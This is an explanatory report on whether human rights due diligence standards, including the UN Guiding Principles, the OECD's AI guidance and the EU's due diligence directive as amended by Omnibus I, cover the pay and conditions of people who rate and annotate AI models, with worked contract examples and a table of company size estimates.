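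A small customer that has little influence over a large supplier should try to gain some, for example by acting with other customers. Many data-work suppliers serve several of the same developers, which makes joint action easier to arrange. But agreements between competitors about prices can raise problems under competition law, so developers would need legal advice on a shared standard for paying raters.

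If pressure fails, the company should consider leaving, but only after examining how this would affect the workers. Meta's exit from its Kenyan supplier Sama shows why a departure can hurt them. The guide makes some allowance for "crucial" suppliers, those that provide something essential for which the buyer has no reasonable alternative. A supplier with the only trained raters in a particular language might qualify. A developer with 15 suppliers for ordinary English comparisons could hardly call any one of them crucial. A company that stays with a crucial supplier while the abuse continues should be able to show what it is doing about it.

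### What UN bodies and the OECD have added

The UN human rights office wrote its guide long before AI companies needed people to rate chatbot answers. Its example for information technology concerns users, whose privacy and access to information may suffer from data sharing or censorship. In 2019 the office launched the B-Tech project, which produces guidance on applying the Principles to technology. Privacy International notes that technology companies have had less scrutiny than other industries, partly because their products are complex.

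In 2018 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a body of independent experts, called on investors to carry out human rights due diligence themselves and to demand it from the companies they invest in. In data work, that call would apply to Mercor's investors, among others.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has dealt with AI supply chains more directly. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are voluntary for companies, but the governments that adhere to them have committed to promote them. In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies the guidelines to companies that supply AI inputs, develop AI, or use it. The suppliers expressly include data annotation firms and digital labour platforms, so a supplier should carry out its own due diligence rather than leave it to the developer.

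The OECD's process adds two steps to the four in the UN version. A company should first build responsible conduct into its policies and management, and at the end it should provide or help provide a remedy where appropriate. The guidance also counts data workers among the people a company should consult. A company may keep trade secrets, but it still has to make a good-faith effort to communicate. For example, a developer could withhold the name of an unreleased model and still tell raters how to complain about their pay.

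Unions had supported the OECD's work on its AI guidance from the start, but the result disappointed them. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information" in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. "Risk-agnostic" is the OECD's own term for its decision not to set out which risks matter most and how to handle each one. The unions wanted concrete actions with clear examples, which workers could compare with what a company does. They also objected that the OECD had failed to acknowledge labour violations in the AI supply chain. This objection is slightly too strong, because the guidance briefly mentions that data enrichment (annotation and similar work) has led to harmful labour practices.

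The OECD took this approach to keep the guidance "evergreen", which is a reasonable aim. Data work has expanded within a few years from outlining pedestrians to writing rubrics for legal advice, and a list from 2020 would have missed much of what raters now do. A list can also lead companies to check only the items on it. And the guidance has to be usable by hospitals and banks as well as by AI developers.

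These are good arguments against a closed list, but the OECD could still have given more examples and labeled them as examples. The UN did this in 2012, and its sentence about late changes to an order is more useful to an underpaid rater than a general instruction to assess risks. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had the same complaint but still considers the guidance useful, particularly for its practical steps and its emphasis on consulting people. It also reports that the OECD will publish online models for particular risks and users. The OECD could answer much of the unions' objection with a worked case about a rating contract, without rewriting the guidance.

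### Has anyone complained to a National Contact Point?

Each government that adheres to the OECD guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints about companies. There are 52. A contact point decides whether to accept a complaint, offers to mediate, and publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations or a finding that the company did not follow the guidelines. It can consider complaints about companies operating "in or from" its country. A rater in a country without a contact point could therefore complain to the one in the developer's home country.

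Data workers do not seem to have used this complaint process much. None of the recent labour complaints that OECD Watch lists mentions data work in its title, though that doesn't prove there has never been a complaint about it. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that contact points received a record 120 complaints in 2025. Thirteen were about the information and communication sector, and most of those companies remain unnamed. Egypt's contact point received its first complaint that year, from an individual, about employment and human rights at a company in this sector. The company could be anything from a telephone operator to an annotation firm.

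The closest known case on pay concerns Uber. An alliance of app-based drivers complained in April 2021 to the Dutch contact point, which published its findings in May 2025. It found that Uber had not done adequate due diligence on drivers' earnings, given a significant risk that those earnings fell below a living wage. It also found fault with how Uber deactivated accounts and consulted drivers. A rater on a crowdwork platform could make nearly the same complaint. The case suggests that a contact point would treat low platform pay as a human rights matter even when the workers are not employees. However, the drivers waited four years for the findings.

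Another case involves Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company whose Colombian subsidiary moderates TikTok posts. Unions filed the original complaint in 2020 about call centres, Covid safety and the right to organise, according to the OECD's summary. The French contact point made six recommendations in 2021. In December 2022, Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union, an international federation.

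The sequence of events in the French NCP's *Circonstance spécifique « Teleperformance en France et dans le monde »* (2022) makes it unclear whether the complaint caused this apparent success. The contact point had tried to bring the two sides together that summer and failed. In early November, press reports described the conditions of the TikTok moderators, and Colombia's labour ministry announced an investigation. Teleperformance announced talks with the union about two weeks later. The complaint may have helped bring about the talks, but publicity and the ministry's investigation probably influenced their timing more.

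Raters would also do better if an NGO or union filed the complaint for them. Among the cases that contact points closed in 2025, they had accepted 86% of those from NGOs and 63% of those from unions, but only 39% of those from individuals. The numbers are small (only eight cases came from unions), and NGOs may choose stronger cases. But a freelancer would have to show how a rating task connects to a particular developer, and many don't know who the client is.

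### Does a standard without enforcement change anything?

A developer can ignore all of this. If the developer in the invented contract owes $25,000 or more and refuses to pay, neither a court nor a contact point will enforce Principle 22. In June 2026, Canada's contact point dealt with a complaint about Amazon's closure of its warehouses in Québec, where workers at one site had formed a union. The union asked for reinstatement and compensation, but such remedies fall outside the contact point's role, according to the Canadian NCP's *Confédération des syndicats nationaux with support from Oxfam and Amazon Canada* (2026). With the same dispute before a labour tribunal, the contact point made no finding about whether Amazon had followed the guidelines, and it invited the company to consider some improvements.

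Under Principle 29, companies should set up complaint channels themselves. But Thomson Reuters reports that platforms often give workers no clear, trusted contact, and that reports of retaliation deter them from complaining.

The objection is mostly right for an individual rater. The Principles give her a strong argument but no dependable way to collect what she is owed. They have, however, influenced legislation. Privacy International describes them as a basis for France's 2017 duty of vigilance law, Germany's 2021 supply chain law and the European Commission's 2022 proposal for a due diligence directive. Lawmakers could adopt a definition of due diligence that governments had already endorsed. This influence is slow, and legislators can leave out whatever they dislike, including duties towards workers several contracts away.

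Binding law has its own failures. A 2016 report to the UN Human Rights Council quotes a description of national legal remedies for corporate abuse as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and cross-border cases are even harder. In work for the OECD, Salvi del Pero points out that soft law is easier to adjust as technology changes. However, it may need enforceable legislation alongside it.

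Teleperformance has faced both kinds of standard. The French contact point closed its case in December 2022 after concluding that the company's measures addressed its recommendations. In September 2026, the union CGT-FAPT, together with the Data Labelers Association and others, served the company with formal notice to rewrite its plan under the vigilance law. According to CGT-FAPT's *Mise en demeure de Teleperformance sur le devoir de vigilance* (2026), they want the plan to protect the thousands of people in Kenya and elsewhere who annotate AI data and moderate content for the group.

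## Does the EU due diligence directive cover AI companies and the people who rate their models?

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will almost certainly require the largest American AI developers to carry out human rights due diligence from 26 July 2029, when its duties begin to apply. This due diligence very probably has to include the people who rate their models, even those who work for a supplier. Mistral, the French developer, and most suppliers of data work are too small for the Directive to cover. The hardest question is how it treats freelancers, who are neither employees nor firms in the ordinary sense.

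### How large does a company have to be?

Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the consolidated text of 18 March 2026, sets the size thresholds for the companies it covers. An EU company must have more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover of more than €1.5 billion. A non-EU company must have a turnover of more than €1.5 billion within the EU, with no minimum number of employees. For the parent company of a group, the thresholds apply to the whole group's figures. All companies must meet their conditions in two consecutive financial years.

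For non-EU companies, the relevant turnover is that of the year before last. When the duties begin in July 2029, that will be 2027 for a company whose financial year is the calendar year. Combined with the two-year rule, this most naturally means turnover must exceed €1.5 billion in both 2026 and 2027. OpenAI's current sales in Europe may therefore affect whether the Directive applies to it from the first day. A company that is below the threshold then can still come under the Directive later.

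The Directive also applies to some smaller companies that earn more than €75 million in royalties from franchises or licences in the EU and have a turnover above €275 million. The agreements must ensure a common identity, a common business concept and uniform methods, as a fast-food chain's do. An AI developer's agreements probably don't, because a bank that pays to use a chatbot in its customer service, for example, keeps its own name and way of doing business.

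When the EU adopted the Directive in 2024, the limits were 1,000 employees and €450 million. Lawmakers raised them in February 2026 through Omnibus I, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). SOMO's *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD* lists 2,907 companies that still meet the thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are based outside the EU. Within the EU, 974 groups are still covered, 71% fewer than under the 2024 version.

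Lawmakers argued that limiting the directive to the very largest companies would reduce the burden on business and still cover the companies with the most influence over their suppliers. The argument about influence is weaker for AI than for cars or clothing, because an AI developer can have few employees and still be a supplier's most important customer. A single client sometimes provides nearly half of a data-work supplier's revenue.

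The employee limit would also exclude a French developer with 4,000 employees and €10 billion in sales. Yet the Directive would cover an American competitor with only 300 employees once its EU sales had exceeded €1.5 billion for two years.

### Which AI companies pass?

The figures below for Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic come from Johnston and mostly date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their EU turnover, so it is estimated as 15% of their revenue, roughly the EU's share of the world economy, converted at $1.15 to the euro. The entries for Meta, Mistral and Teleperformance are rough estimates of size.

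| Company | Size | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024 | Yes |
| Microsoft | More than $200 billion in revenue worldwide, with tens of billions from Europe | Yes |
| Meta | Tens of billions of dollars a year from Europe (estimate) | Yes |
| OpenAI | More than $11 billion worldwide projected for 2025, or about €1.4 billion from the EU (estimate) | Very probably by 2029 |
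| Anthropic | Up to $34.5 billion worldwide projected for 2027, or about €4.5 billion from the EU (estimate) | Very probably by 2029 |
| Mistral | Well under 5,000 employees (estimate) | Almost certainly not |
| Scale AI | No published EU turnover | Probably not (estimate) |
| Teleperformance | About €10 billion in revenue and hundreds of thousands of employees (estimate) | Yes |

Alphabet would exceed the limit even if the EU accounted for only 2% of its revenue from the wider region. OpenAI is a closer call on the 2025 figures, since it would have needed about $11.5 billion in worldwide revenue to reach the limit. But its annualised revenue nearly doubled in the six months to June 2025, from $5.5 billion to $10 billion, so it seems unlikely to stay below the limit for long. Anthropic would reach the limit if its 2027 revenue matched the top of its projection and just over 5% of that came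 from the EU. Johnston also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to qualify soon, though he was applying the old limit of €450 million.

Most suppliers are too small, or do too little business in Europe, for the directive to cover them. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026. It would have to earn about 86% of that in the EU to be covered, and its best-known customers are American. Scale AI is probably in a similar position. Meta's deal for 49% of Scale AI doesn't change this by itself, because a supplier counts as a subsidiary only if the parent company controls it.

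Raters can have some protection even if their employer is too small to meet the directive's size test, because a developer that meets it has to look for harm at its suppliers, including those that don't. Teleperformance, a supplier, meets the test itself, so it will have to examine how its own group treats annotators in Kenya even if their work is for a small developer.

The Directive can also reach annotators through companies that buy AI or labelled data. A large German carmaker that buys labelled street scenes has annotators in its supply chain. So does a large insurer that builds its customer service on a Mistral model, although Mistral itself is outside the Directive. Johnston notes that due diligence laws in general can affect AI supply chains through companies that don't develop AI models.

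The rules for American companies could still change before 2029. In a 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU promised to ensure that the Directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, according to *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026). The US government has since pressed for the Directive to apply only to EU companies, according to *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (Abdulla, 2026). American business groups were still lobbying in November. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026) describes the Directive as a threat to the American economy and to US sovereignty.

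If the EU gave in, Teleperformance would be the only company in the table still clearly covered. A European subsidiary of Google or Microsoft could still be covered on its own, but only if it had more than 5,000 employees and the required turnover.

In *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, campaigners Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026) recommend that EU countries cover more companies than the Directive requires when they write it into national law. The Directive appears to allow this, since the size limits are not among the provisions that countries must copy without changes. The European Commission must also report by July 2031 on whether to return to the limits of 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether to add companies in high-risk sectors.

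### Is rating part of the "chain of activities"?

A company covered by the Directive must look for harm in its own operations, its subsidiaries' operations, and those of business partners in its chain of activities. Article 3(1)(g) defines this chain, and its upstream part is the part relevant to raters.

The definition begins with "activities of a company's upstream business partners", meaning those that contribute to a product or service before it reaches the customer. Scale AI is upstream of OpenAI when it supplies preference data. Some raters score the answers of a chatbot already on the market, but their work should count as upstream too, because the developer uses it to correct the model or train the next one. If it didn't, it would probably fall outside the chain, since the downstream part covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product.

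The activities must also be "related to the production of goods or the provision of services" by the company. A chatbot subscription is a service, and ratings that shape the chatbot's answers are related to it. This wording also seems to cover people who moderate posts for a social network. A developer would have a better argument that it excludes ratings for a research model that is never released, since the developer would not be providing a service with that model. But it would have to show that the preference data, which is easy to reuse, stayed in that project.

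The directive then lists examples, several of which concern physical goods, such as extraction, manufacture and transport. Lawyers don't need to settle whether a set of labels is a "part" of a product, because "including" shows that the list is not complete, and its last item is "the development of the product or the service". Developers use RLHF to turn a model that predicts text into a usable chatbot, which is hard to describe as anything other than development. Rating answers to test a model also fits, since testing is a normal part of developing a product.

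Johnston reached the same conclusion, noting that the definition of "chain of activities" includes services and expressly mentions their development. In his view, AI companies are therefore responsible for the software side of their supply chains as well as the hardware side, including the mining of minerals for their chips. He was writing about the 2024 version of the Directive, which had lower thresholds and earlier dates, but his argument about the definition still holds because Omnibus I did not change it.

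BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, also expects that technology companies will have to consider content moderators and "data enrichment workers". This is a practitioner's view of what the law will require, and no court has confirmed it.

Omnibus I could have excluded many raters in another way. BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* explains that the Commission had proposed to limit due diligence to direct business partners unless a company had plausible information about harm further down the chain. Parliament then restored a risk-based approach across the whole chain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The final text follows Parliament on this point, and Van den Berghe and colleagues read it as covering companies' entire supply chains. If OpenAI buys from Scale AI and a separate company runs the platform, that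 company is an indirect business partner, and OpenAI's due diligence extends to it.

The definition covers work regardless of where people do it or where the users are. A GlobalLogic employee in the United States who rates Gemini's answers is part of Google's chain of activities. This reach beyond Europe helps explain the American objections, but a law that covered only European raters would miss most of the low-paid work.

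Free datasets are a more doubtful case. Suppose a university pays students to label images and publishes the labeled dataset, and a developer downloads the dataset. The university has no commercial agreement with the developer, so it isn't a direct business partner. An indirect partner has to perform "business operations" related to the company's products, and academic research may not qualify. A data company that sells the same kind of labels ready-made is a business partner, even if its workers finished labeling before the developer became a customer.

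A developer would also have a weak argument that following the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems, frees it from the Directive's duties on raters' conditions. If the Directive conflicts with another EU law that has the same objectives and more extensive or specific duties, the other law prevails, and BIICL warns that companies may rely on this rule. But the AI Act's risk management rules deal with harm that high-risk AI systems may cause to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a developer can follow them fully without finding out what its raters earn.

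### Where do freelancers fit?

The European Union defines a business partner as "an entity" that has a commercial agreement with the company or that performs business operations related to the company's products, services or operations. An outsourcing firm is an entity, and its raters are its employees. But a freelancer on a crowdwork platform also has a commercial agreement and might count as an entity.

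The most convincing reading is that the platform is the business partner and the freelancer is a person whom the platform's operations may harm. The Directive defines an adverse human rights impact as an impact on "persons", who don't have to be employees. The protected rights listed in its Annex include "an adequate living income for self-employed workers and smallholders". Listing this right would have little point if a company could dismiss every complaint about it because the person was self-employed.

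The definition of stakeholders, the people a company has to consult, also seems to cover freelancers. Article 3(1)(n) first lists employees of the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners, along with their trade unions. That group excludes freelancers, but the definition also includes individuals whose rights or interests a business partner's operations could directly affect. A platform that sets a freelancer's rate and can close her account clearly affects her directly. The definition also includes the "legitimate representatives" of such individuals, so an association of freelance labellers should count even if it isn't legally a trade union.

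Omnibus I's introductory text describes the people to consult as "workers" instead of employees. That supports the same reading, though introductory text can only help interpret the binding articles.

A developer's lawyer might still argue that the freelancer is herself a business partner, since the Directive doesn't define "entity". Companies from outside the EU can appoint "a natural or legal person" as their representative, and this explicit mention of individuals suggests that "entity" alone may not include them. But the drafters wrote "legal entity" in the definition of a human rights impact and only "entity" in the definition of a business partner, which suggests that "entity" may be broader. They also defined small and medium-sized firms "irrespective of [their] legal form" and treated such firms as possible business partners. A freelancer with a registered one-person business could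 fit that description.

Treating a rater only as a business partner would lead to absurd results. Companies have to seek assurances from business partners that they will follow a code of conduct, so a developer might ask a freelancer in Nairobi to promise to pay herself a living income, even though her rate depends on the developer and the platform.

A person can be both a business partner and a victim. A cocoa farmer who sells to a chocolate company's supplier runs a small business, and the Annex still protects the farmer's income. The same should be true of a freelance rater. Treating her as a partner may make sense if she rents out her account and pays other people to do the tasks, because she could then harm them. But it should not reduce what the developer or platform has to do about her own pay.

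If a developer hires freelancers itself, sets their rates and deadlines, and closes their accounts, any harm from those decisions comes from its own operations. The Directive requires the developer to examine that harm whether or not the freelancers are also business partners. A developer therefore can't avoid this duty by replacing its suppliers with its own platform.

The Directive applies less clearly to marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Amazon runs the platform but its customers post tasks and set prices. Suspending a worker or withholding her money is part of Amazon's own operations, but if a customer offers a dollar for an hour's work, the low rate is first of all the customer's doing. Customers are not normally upstream business partners, and the downstream part of the chain doesn't cover what they do with a service. Amazon would probably say that it has no duty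 over the price. A worker could reply that Amazon designs the marketplace, takes a fee and could set a minimum rate, all of which are its own operations. The worker seems to have the better argument, but this is much less certain than when the platform sets the rate itself. A customer large enough to come under the Directive would also have to examine the rates it offers.

### Which rights does a freelancer have under the Annex?

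The entry on living income is part of a broader right to just and favourable conditions of work, which also covers safe and healthy conditions and reasonable limits on working hours. These protections are not limited to employees, so a freelancer who labels violent images without any limit on exposure can rely on the same entry as one who is underpaid. The entries on privacy and forced labour are even broader because they protect any person.

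The entry on trade unions refers to "workers" without defining them. It relies on UN treaties and labour conventions that protect the right to organise, so freelancers have a good case for being included. Equal pay is harder for them to claim because the Annex prohibits unequal treatment "in employment", including unequal pay for work of equal value. A freelancer who earns less than an employee for the same ratings may fall outside that wording. She would usually do better to argue that her income is too low to live on.

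The Annex doesn't specify the amount of an adequate living income or the hours someone must work to earn it. But it describes the income as something people "earn in return from their work and production". That wording fits a living rate for every hour worked, though a court could read it differently.

A rater whose contract calls her a freelancer may also legally be an employee. In its directive on platform work, the European Union (2024) notes that many courts have reclassified self-employed people as employees after finding that platforms directed and controlled them. A reclassified rater would have a claim to a living wage instead of a living income, and would clearly count among the employees whom companies must consult. In most cases, reclassification would simplify her position but would not determine whether the due diligence directive protects her.

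For a European developer, however, reclassification could decide whether the Directive applies. People in non-standard work count towards the 5,000-employee threshold if they meet the EU Court of Justice's criteria for being workers, and part-timers count according to their hours. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €2 billion, 3,000 full-time staff and 8,000 freelance raters, hired directly for an average of 12 hours a week. If the raters are really self-employed, the company has 3,000 employees and is outside the Directive. If they are workers and a full-time week is 40 hours, they count as 2,400 full-time employees. The company then has 5,400 employees and is covered.

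### Who will settle these questions?

No court has ruled on how the Directive treats freelance raters, and companies don't yet have duties under it. The Commission may answer the question sooner in its guidelines. It consulted the public on them between 12 June and 24 July 2026 and plans to adopt a set in the first quarter of 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). The legal deadline for the general guidelines is 26 July 2027.

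The Commission has to issue guidance on specific sectors and on consulting stakeholders, among other subjects. National Law Review's *European Commission Opens Consultation CS3D Implementation Guidelines* adds that the first package should deal with purchasing practices, which would be a natural place to discuss task rates and deadlines. The Commission could remove much of the doubt with examples of a freelancer on a crowdwork platform and a marketplace where customers set the price. National regulators would probably follow such examples, but the Court of Justice would still have the final say on what "entity" means.

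## What would a covered company have to do, and what could a rater do if it failed?

A developer covered by the Directive would have to find out where its raters are likely to suffer harm, and change its prices and deadlines if they contribute to that harm. If it failed, a rater abroad could complain to the developer or to a European authority at little cost. Winning compensation in court would be much harder, partly because Omnibus I removed the EU-wide rules on when companies are liable.

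The duties are in Articles 7 to 16. Article 7 requires a due diligence policy, including a code of conduct that extends to business partners. The developer has to consult its own employees on this policy, but not the raters who work for a supplier.

### Would the developer find the problem?

Article 8 describes a two-stage search. In the first stage, a scoping exercise "based solely on reasonably available information", the company identifies the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. Omnibus I explains in its introductory text that companies will generally not question their business partners at this stage.

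A developer can learn much of what it needs to know about the risks in data work from public sources. These include surveys by Fairwork and AWU-CWA, the lawsuits against Scale AI and Meta, and the OECD's guidance on AI, which names annotation firms. Under the Directive, companies should also consider whether a supplier is itself subject to a due diligence law, and most data-work suppliers are not.

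The developer may learn even more from its own contracts. In the invented contract at 45 cents per comparison, each comparison takes six minutes, so the supplier receives $4.50 per hour of rating. If raters spend a fifth of their time on unpaid tests and waiting, they can earn at most $3.60 an hour overall, even if the supplier passes on every cent. That is less than the $4 an hour needed for a living income in their area. The developer could work this out from its own price and a published estimate of unpaid time.

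A developer has to assess in depth only the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, so it could still notice data work and decide not to look further. Google and Microsoft also buy hardware whose supply chains go back to mines, and might rank the risks in those supply chains first. A company that mainly sells access to its models would find it harder to leave out the people who rate them.

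In the second stage, the company may question suppliers where it needs the information. If a supplier has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only for what it can't reasonably get in another way. Most data-work suppliers are probably below this limit, because they can have a huge freelance workforce and few employees. Mercor, for example, may count as a smaller partner despite the size of its network. (The rule that can count freelancers as employees when testing whether a company is covered does not expressly apply here.)

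The limit should spare a small labelling firm from filling in the same questionnaire for ten customers, but it shouldn't prevent a developer from asking about pay on its own project. Surveys can show that unpaid waiting is common, but only the platform has records of how long these raters waited last month. The developer can also ask the raters, and Article 13 already requires it to consult affected people at this stage.

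Suppliers may keep trade secrets, but under Article 5 this protection does not cover subcontractors' names or essential information about harm when the developer needs them. Foreign law could be a bigger obstacle. García Esteban reports that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that the Directive requires, which could affect developers that use annotators in China.

The option to start with direct partners is more worrying. It applies where harm is "equally likely to occur or equally severe" in several areas. Suppose a developer buys ratings directly from an American outsourcing firm and also from a supplier that uses a separate platform in Kenya. Underpayment might be equally likely in both places but much more severe in Kenya. Read literally, the "or" would let the developer assess the American firm first. That would defeat the purpose of looking for the worst harm, so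 a regulator should allow this option only where the risks are about equal in both likelihood and severity.

A company that searches properly but still misses a problem faces no penalty. But Articles 10 and 11 also require a company to act on harm it "should have" identified, so a developer that ignored years of published reports would have a poor defence.

### What would it have to change?

Article 10 covers harm that might happen, Article 11 covers harm that has already begun, and both set out nearly the same measures. The developer has to seek a promise from its direct suppliers that they will follow its code of conduct and will get similar promises from their own partners. It must also check that they comply. If they don't, it may seek a promise directly from a platform further down the chain.

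A supplier can't keep a promise to pay a living income if the developer's price is too low, so the Directive lists changes to the developer's own "purchasing practices" among the required measures. This is probably the most useful duty for raters, since the developer often sets the price, the deadline and the time allowed per task.

Under the 45-cent contract, the raters' total pay would have to rise from $150,000 to $250,000. If the supplier kept its $75,000, the developer would have to pay 65 cents per comparison, or $325,000 in all. The Directive doesn't specify who should bear the extra $100,000, and the developer could ask the supplier to accept less. The Directive covers only large companies, so the developer could hardly argue that it can't afford the increase.

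Time limits belong here too, because if the developer cuts the time raters are given, a clause requiring the supplier to treat them fairly would not restore it.

The Directive also requires a developer to help small and medium-sized partners that need it. A labelling firm of 100 people might need training, or a guarantee of future orders before it can commit to higher wages. If compliance would threaten the firm's survival, the developer must offer proportionate financial support. The developer also pays for any independent audit of a partner of this size. Mercor almost certainly has too much revenue to qualify.

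If a company can't address every harm at once, Article 9 lets it start with the most severe and most likely ones. It must deal with those within a reasonable time and then address the rest. But it can't be fined merely for leaving a less significant harm until later, and a developer might treat raters' pay as less significant.

### When would it have to stop buying?

If these measures fail, the developer must stop signing new contracts with the supplier or extending existing ones. It must also suspend the work concerned where the law governing the contract allows this, and adopt a stronger action plan if there is a reasonable chance of success. Omnibus I removed the 2024 text's duty to end some relationships altogether.

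Member states must make suspension possible in contracts governed by their own law, but a contract between two American companies will probably be governed by American law. In that case the developer would need to write in a right to suspend. Many developers could simply not send the next batch of tasks, to the same effect.

A freelancer stops earning the day a contract is suspended. To limit this damage, the Directive requires the developer to assess, before suspending, whether doing so would cause harm "manifestly more severe" than the original problem. If it would, the developer can keep buying from the supplier. If the developer does suspend, it must take steps to reduce the effects and give the supplier reasonable notice.

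The raters have no right to notice. Omnibus I also narrowed the duty to consult them, which now applies only when a company is identifying harm, drawing up action plans or designing remedies. A developer would have to ask raters about a plan to raise their pay, but not about a decision to stop sending them work. This is a serious omission, given Meta's departure from its Kenyan supplier.

A developer can also keep buying from the supplier while it reasonably expects the stronger plan to succeed, and it can't be fined or held liable merely for doing so. This is sensible if the supplier is actually raising pay. A regulator would need to watch for plans that a developer renews every year with no change in what raters earn.

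### Who gets a remedy, and how would a rater complain?

Under Article 12, a company must provide a remedy if it "caused or jointly caused" the harm. The UN Guiding Principles say "contribute" rather than "jointly caused", but the developer that paid 45 cents would probably owe a remedy under either standard. The Directive defines a remedy as putting people as nearly as possible in the position they would have been in without the harm, in proportion to the company's part in it. Neither the Directive nor the Principles have a formula for splitting the $100,000.

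At 80 cents, the supplier could have paid a living income and chose not to. The developer may then offer a remedy but doesn't have to, unless its failure to ask about pay is one of the "acts or omissions" that count as a joint cause of harm under Article 11. Even if that failure doesn't count, the developer may have broken its duty to identify the problem, so it could face a fine but owe the raters nothing under Article 12.

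Article 14 requires the developer to run a complaints procedure for people affected by its chain of activities and for the unions and organisations that represent them. If a complaint is well-founded, the harm counts as identified, which a published report alone can't ensure, and the developer must take appropriate measures even if its scoping exercise had left data work out. The rater is entitled to reasons for the decision and, if the harm is severe, to a meeting with the company's representatives. The developer must also take reasonable steps to prevent retaliation, including by keeping the rater's name confidential.

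A rater who knows her project only by a code name may not know which developer to complain to. The Directive allows companies to run a joint complaints procedure, which would suit data work well. If Scale AI's customers shared one, a freelance rater could report her project's code name, and the companies could work out whose project it was.

Article 15 requires the developer to review its measures at least every five years. ClientEarth's *CSDDD after Omnibus I* notes that the interval used to be one year. This duty is weaker than it looks, because rating projects can begin and end many times between scheduled reviews. The developer must review sooner after a significant change or if it has reason to think its measures no longer work, so a surge in complaints should trigger a review.

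Article 16 requires an annual public statement, but only for financial years that start in 2030 or later. A company whose financial year is the calendar year could publish its first one as late as December 2031. Companies that report under the EU's separate sustainability reporting rules don't have to publish this statement.

### Which country would supervise an American developer?

A developer from outside the EU answers to the authority of the member state where it has a branch. If it has no branch, or has branches in several countries, it answers to the authority of the country where it makes most of its EU turnover. A branch is part of the company itself, so a separately incorporated subsidiary in Dublin probably doesn't count as one.

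Under these rules, a developer without a branch could open one in a country where it expected lenient enforcement. *Navigating the EU’s Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a paper on American companies, warns that uneven enforcement may encourage such forum shopping.

Anyone who has objective reasons to believe that a company is breaking the rules can submit a "substantiated concern" to any supervisory authority in the EU. A rater in Manila could write to the French authority, which would have to pass her concern to the authority responsible for the company if that was in another country. She can ask the authority to protect her identity, and it has to tell her the result and its reasons. If national law recognises her legitimate interest in the matter, she can also ask a court to review the authority's decision or its failure to act.

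The authority can demand information and order the company to stop the breach. It can also order a remedy where appropriate. This is the only way a rater might get money under the Directive without the developer's agreement or a lawsuit. But the authority would need local cooperation to inspect a rating centre in Nairobi, so it would depend heavily on documents from the developer and evidence from workers.

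The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, calculated for the whole group when the company is its ultimate parent. For Microsoft, this would be over $6 billion. A fine over one rating contract would be far lower, because the authority must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the money the company saved and what it did to put things right. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) explains that the 2024 version required countries to set their maximum at 5% or higher. Now every country must use 3%.

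### Could a rater in Nairobi or Manila sue?

Suppose a rater in Nairobi worked 20 hours a week for 50 weeks and earned $2.40 an hour instead of $4, losing $1,600. To sue an American developer for that money in Europe, she would first need a court there to accept the case. EU law generally lets people sue a company in the member state where it is based, but whether a court can hear a case against a company based in California depends mostly on each member state's own rules.

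The court would then have to decide which law applies. For claims outside a contract, this is normally the law of the country where the damage occurred, here probably Kenya. Under Kenyan negligence law, breaching a European due diligence duty might not be grounds for compensation.

The 2024 Directive would have helped with both the choice of law and the basis for her claim. Article 29(1) created an EU-level ground for liability, according to *EP’s First Reading on the Proposal* (2025) from the private international law association EAPIL. The Directive also required member states to apply their liability rules even where foreign law would otherwise govern the case. Omnibus I deleted both provisions. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* concludes that access to justice will now depend on the member state and the applicable law.

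The old rules would not have helped every rater, because they excluded liability for damage that a business partner alone had caused. The developer that paid 80 cents could have relied on this exclusion. The one that paid 45 cents would have been much more exposed to liability, and its raters lost the most from the change.

Omnibus I also deleted the requirement to let unions and NGOs bring cases on behalf of victims, though national law may still allow it. This deletion could matter more to data workers than the choice of law, because a cross-border lawsuit over one rater's $1,600 loss wouldn't be worth bringing, while a union acting for 2,000 raters with the same loss could claim $3.2 million.

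The remaining protections are useful only to someone who already has a claim under national law. If a court holds a company liable under that law for failing in its due diligence, the victim must be able to get full compensation. Countries must allow at least five years to sue, and the period can't start until the victim knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, who was responsible. This would help a rater who learns only years later which developer was behind a code name. Courts must also be able to order a developer to hand over evidence if the claim is plausible, and the cost of suing must not be prohibitive.

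### Was Omnibus I a reasonable cut?

The European Union's official case begins with cost, citing a report on European competitiveness that called due diligence "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU argues that companies should concentrate on the most likely and severe harm, and that large buyers should stop sending small suppliers requests for information they don't need. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the original law's broad aims in *The U.S. Business Perspective on the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* but feared excessive and possibly frivolous lawsuits.

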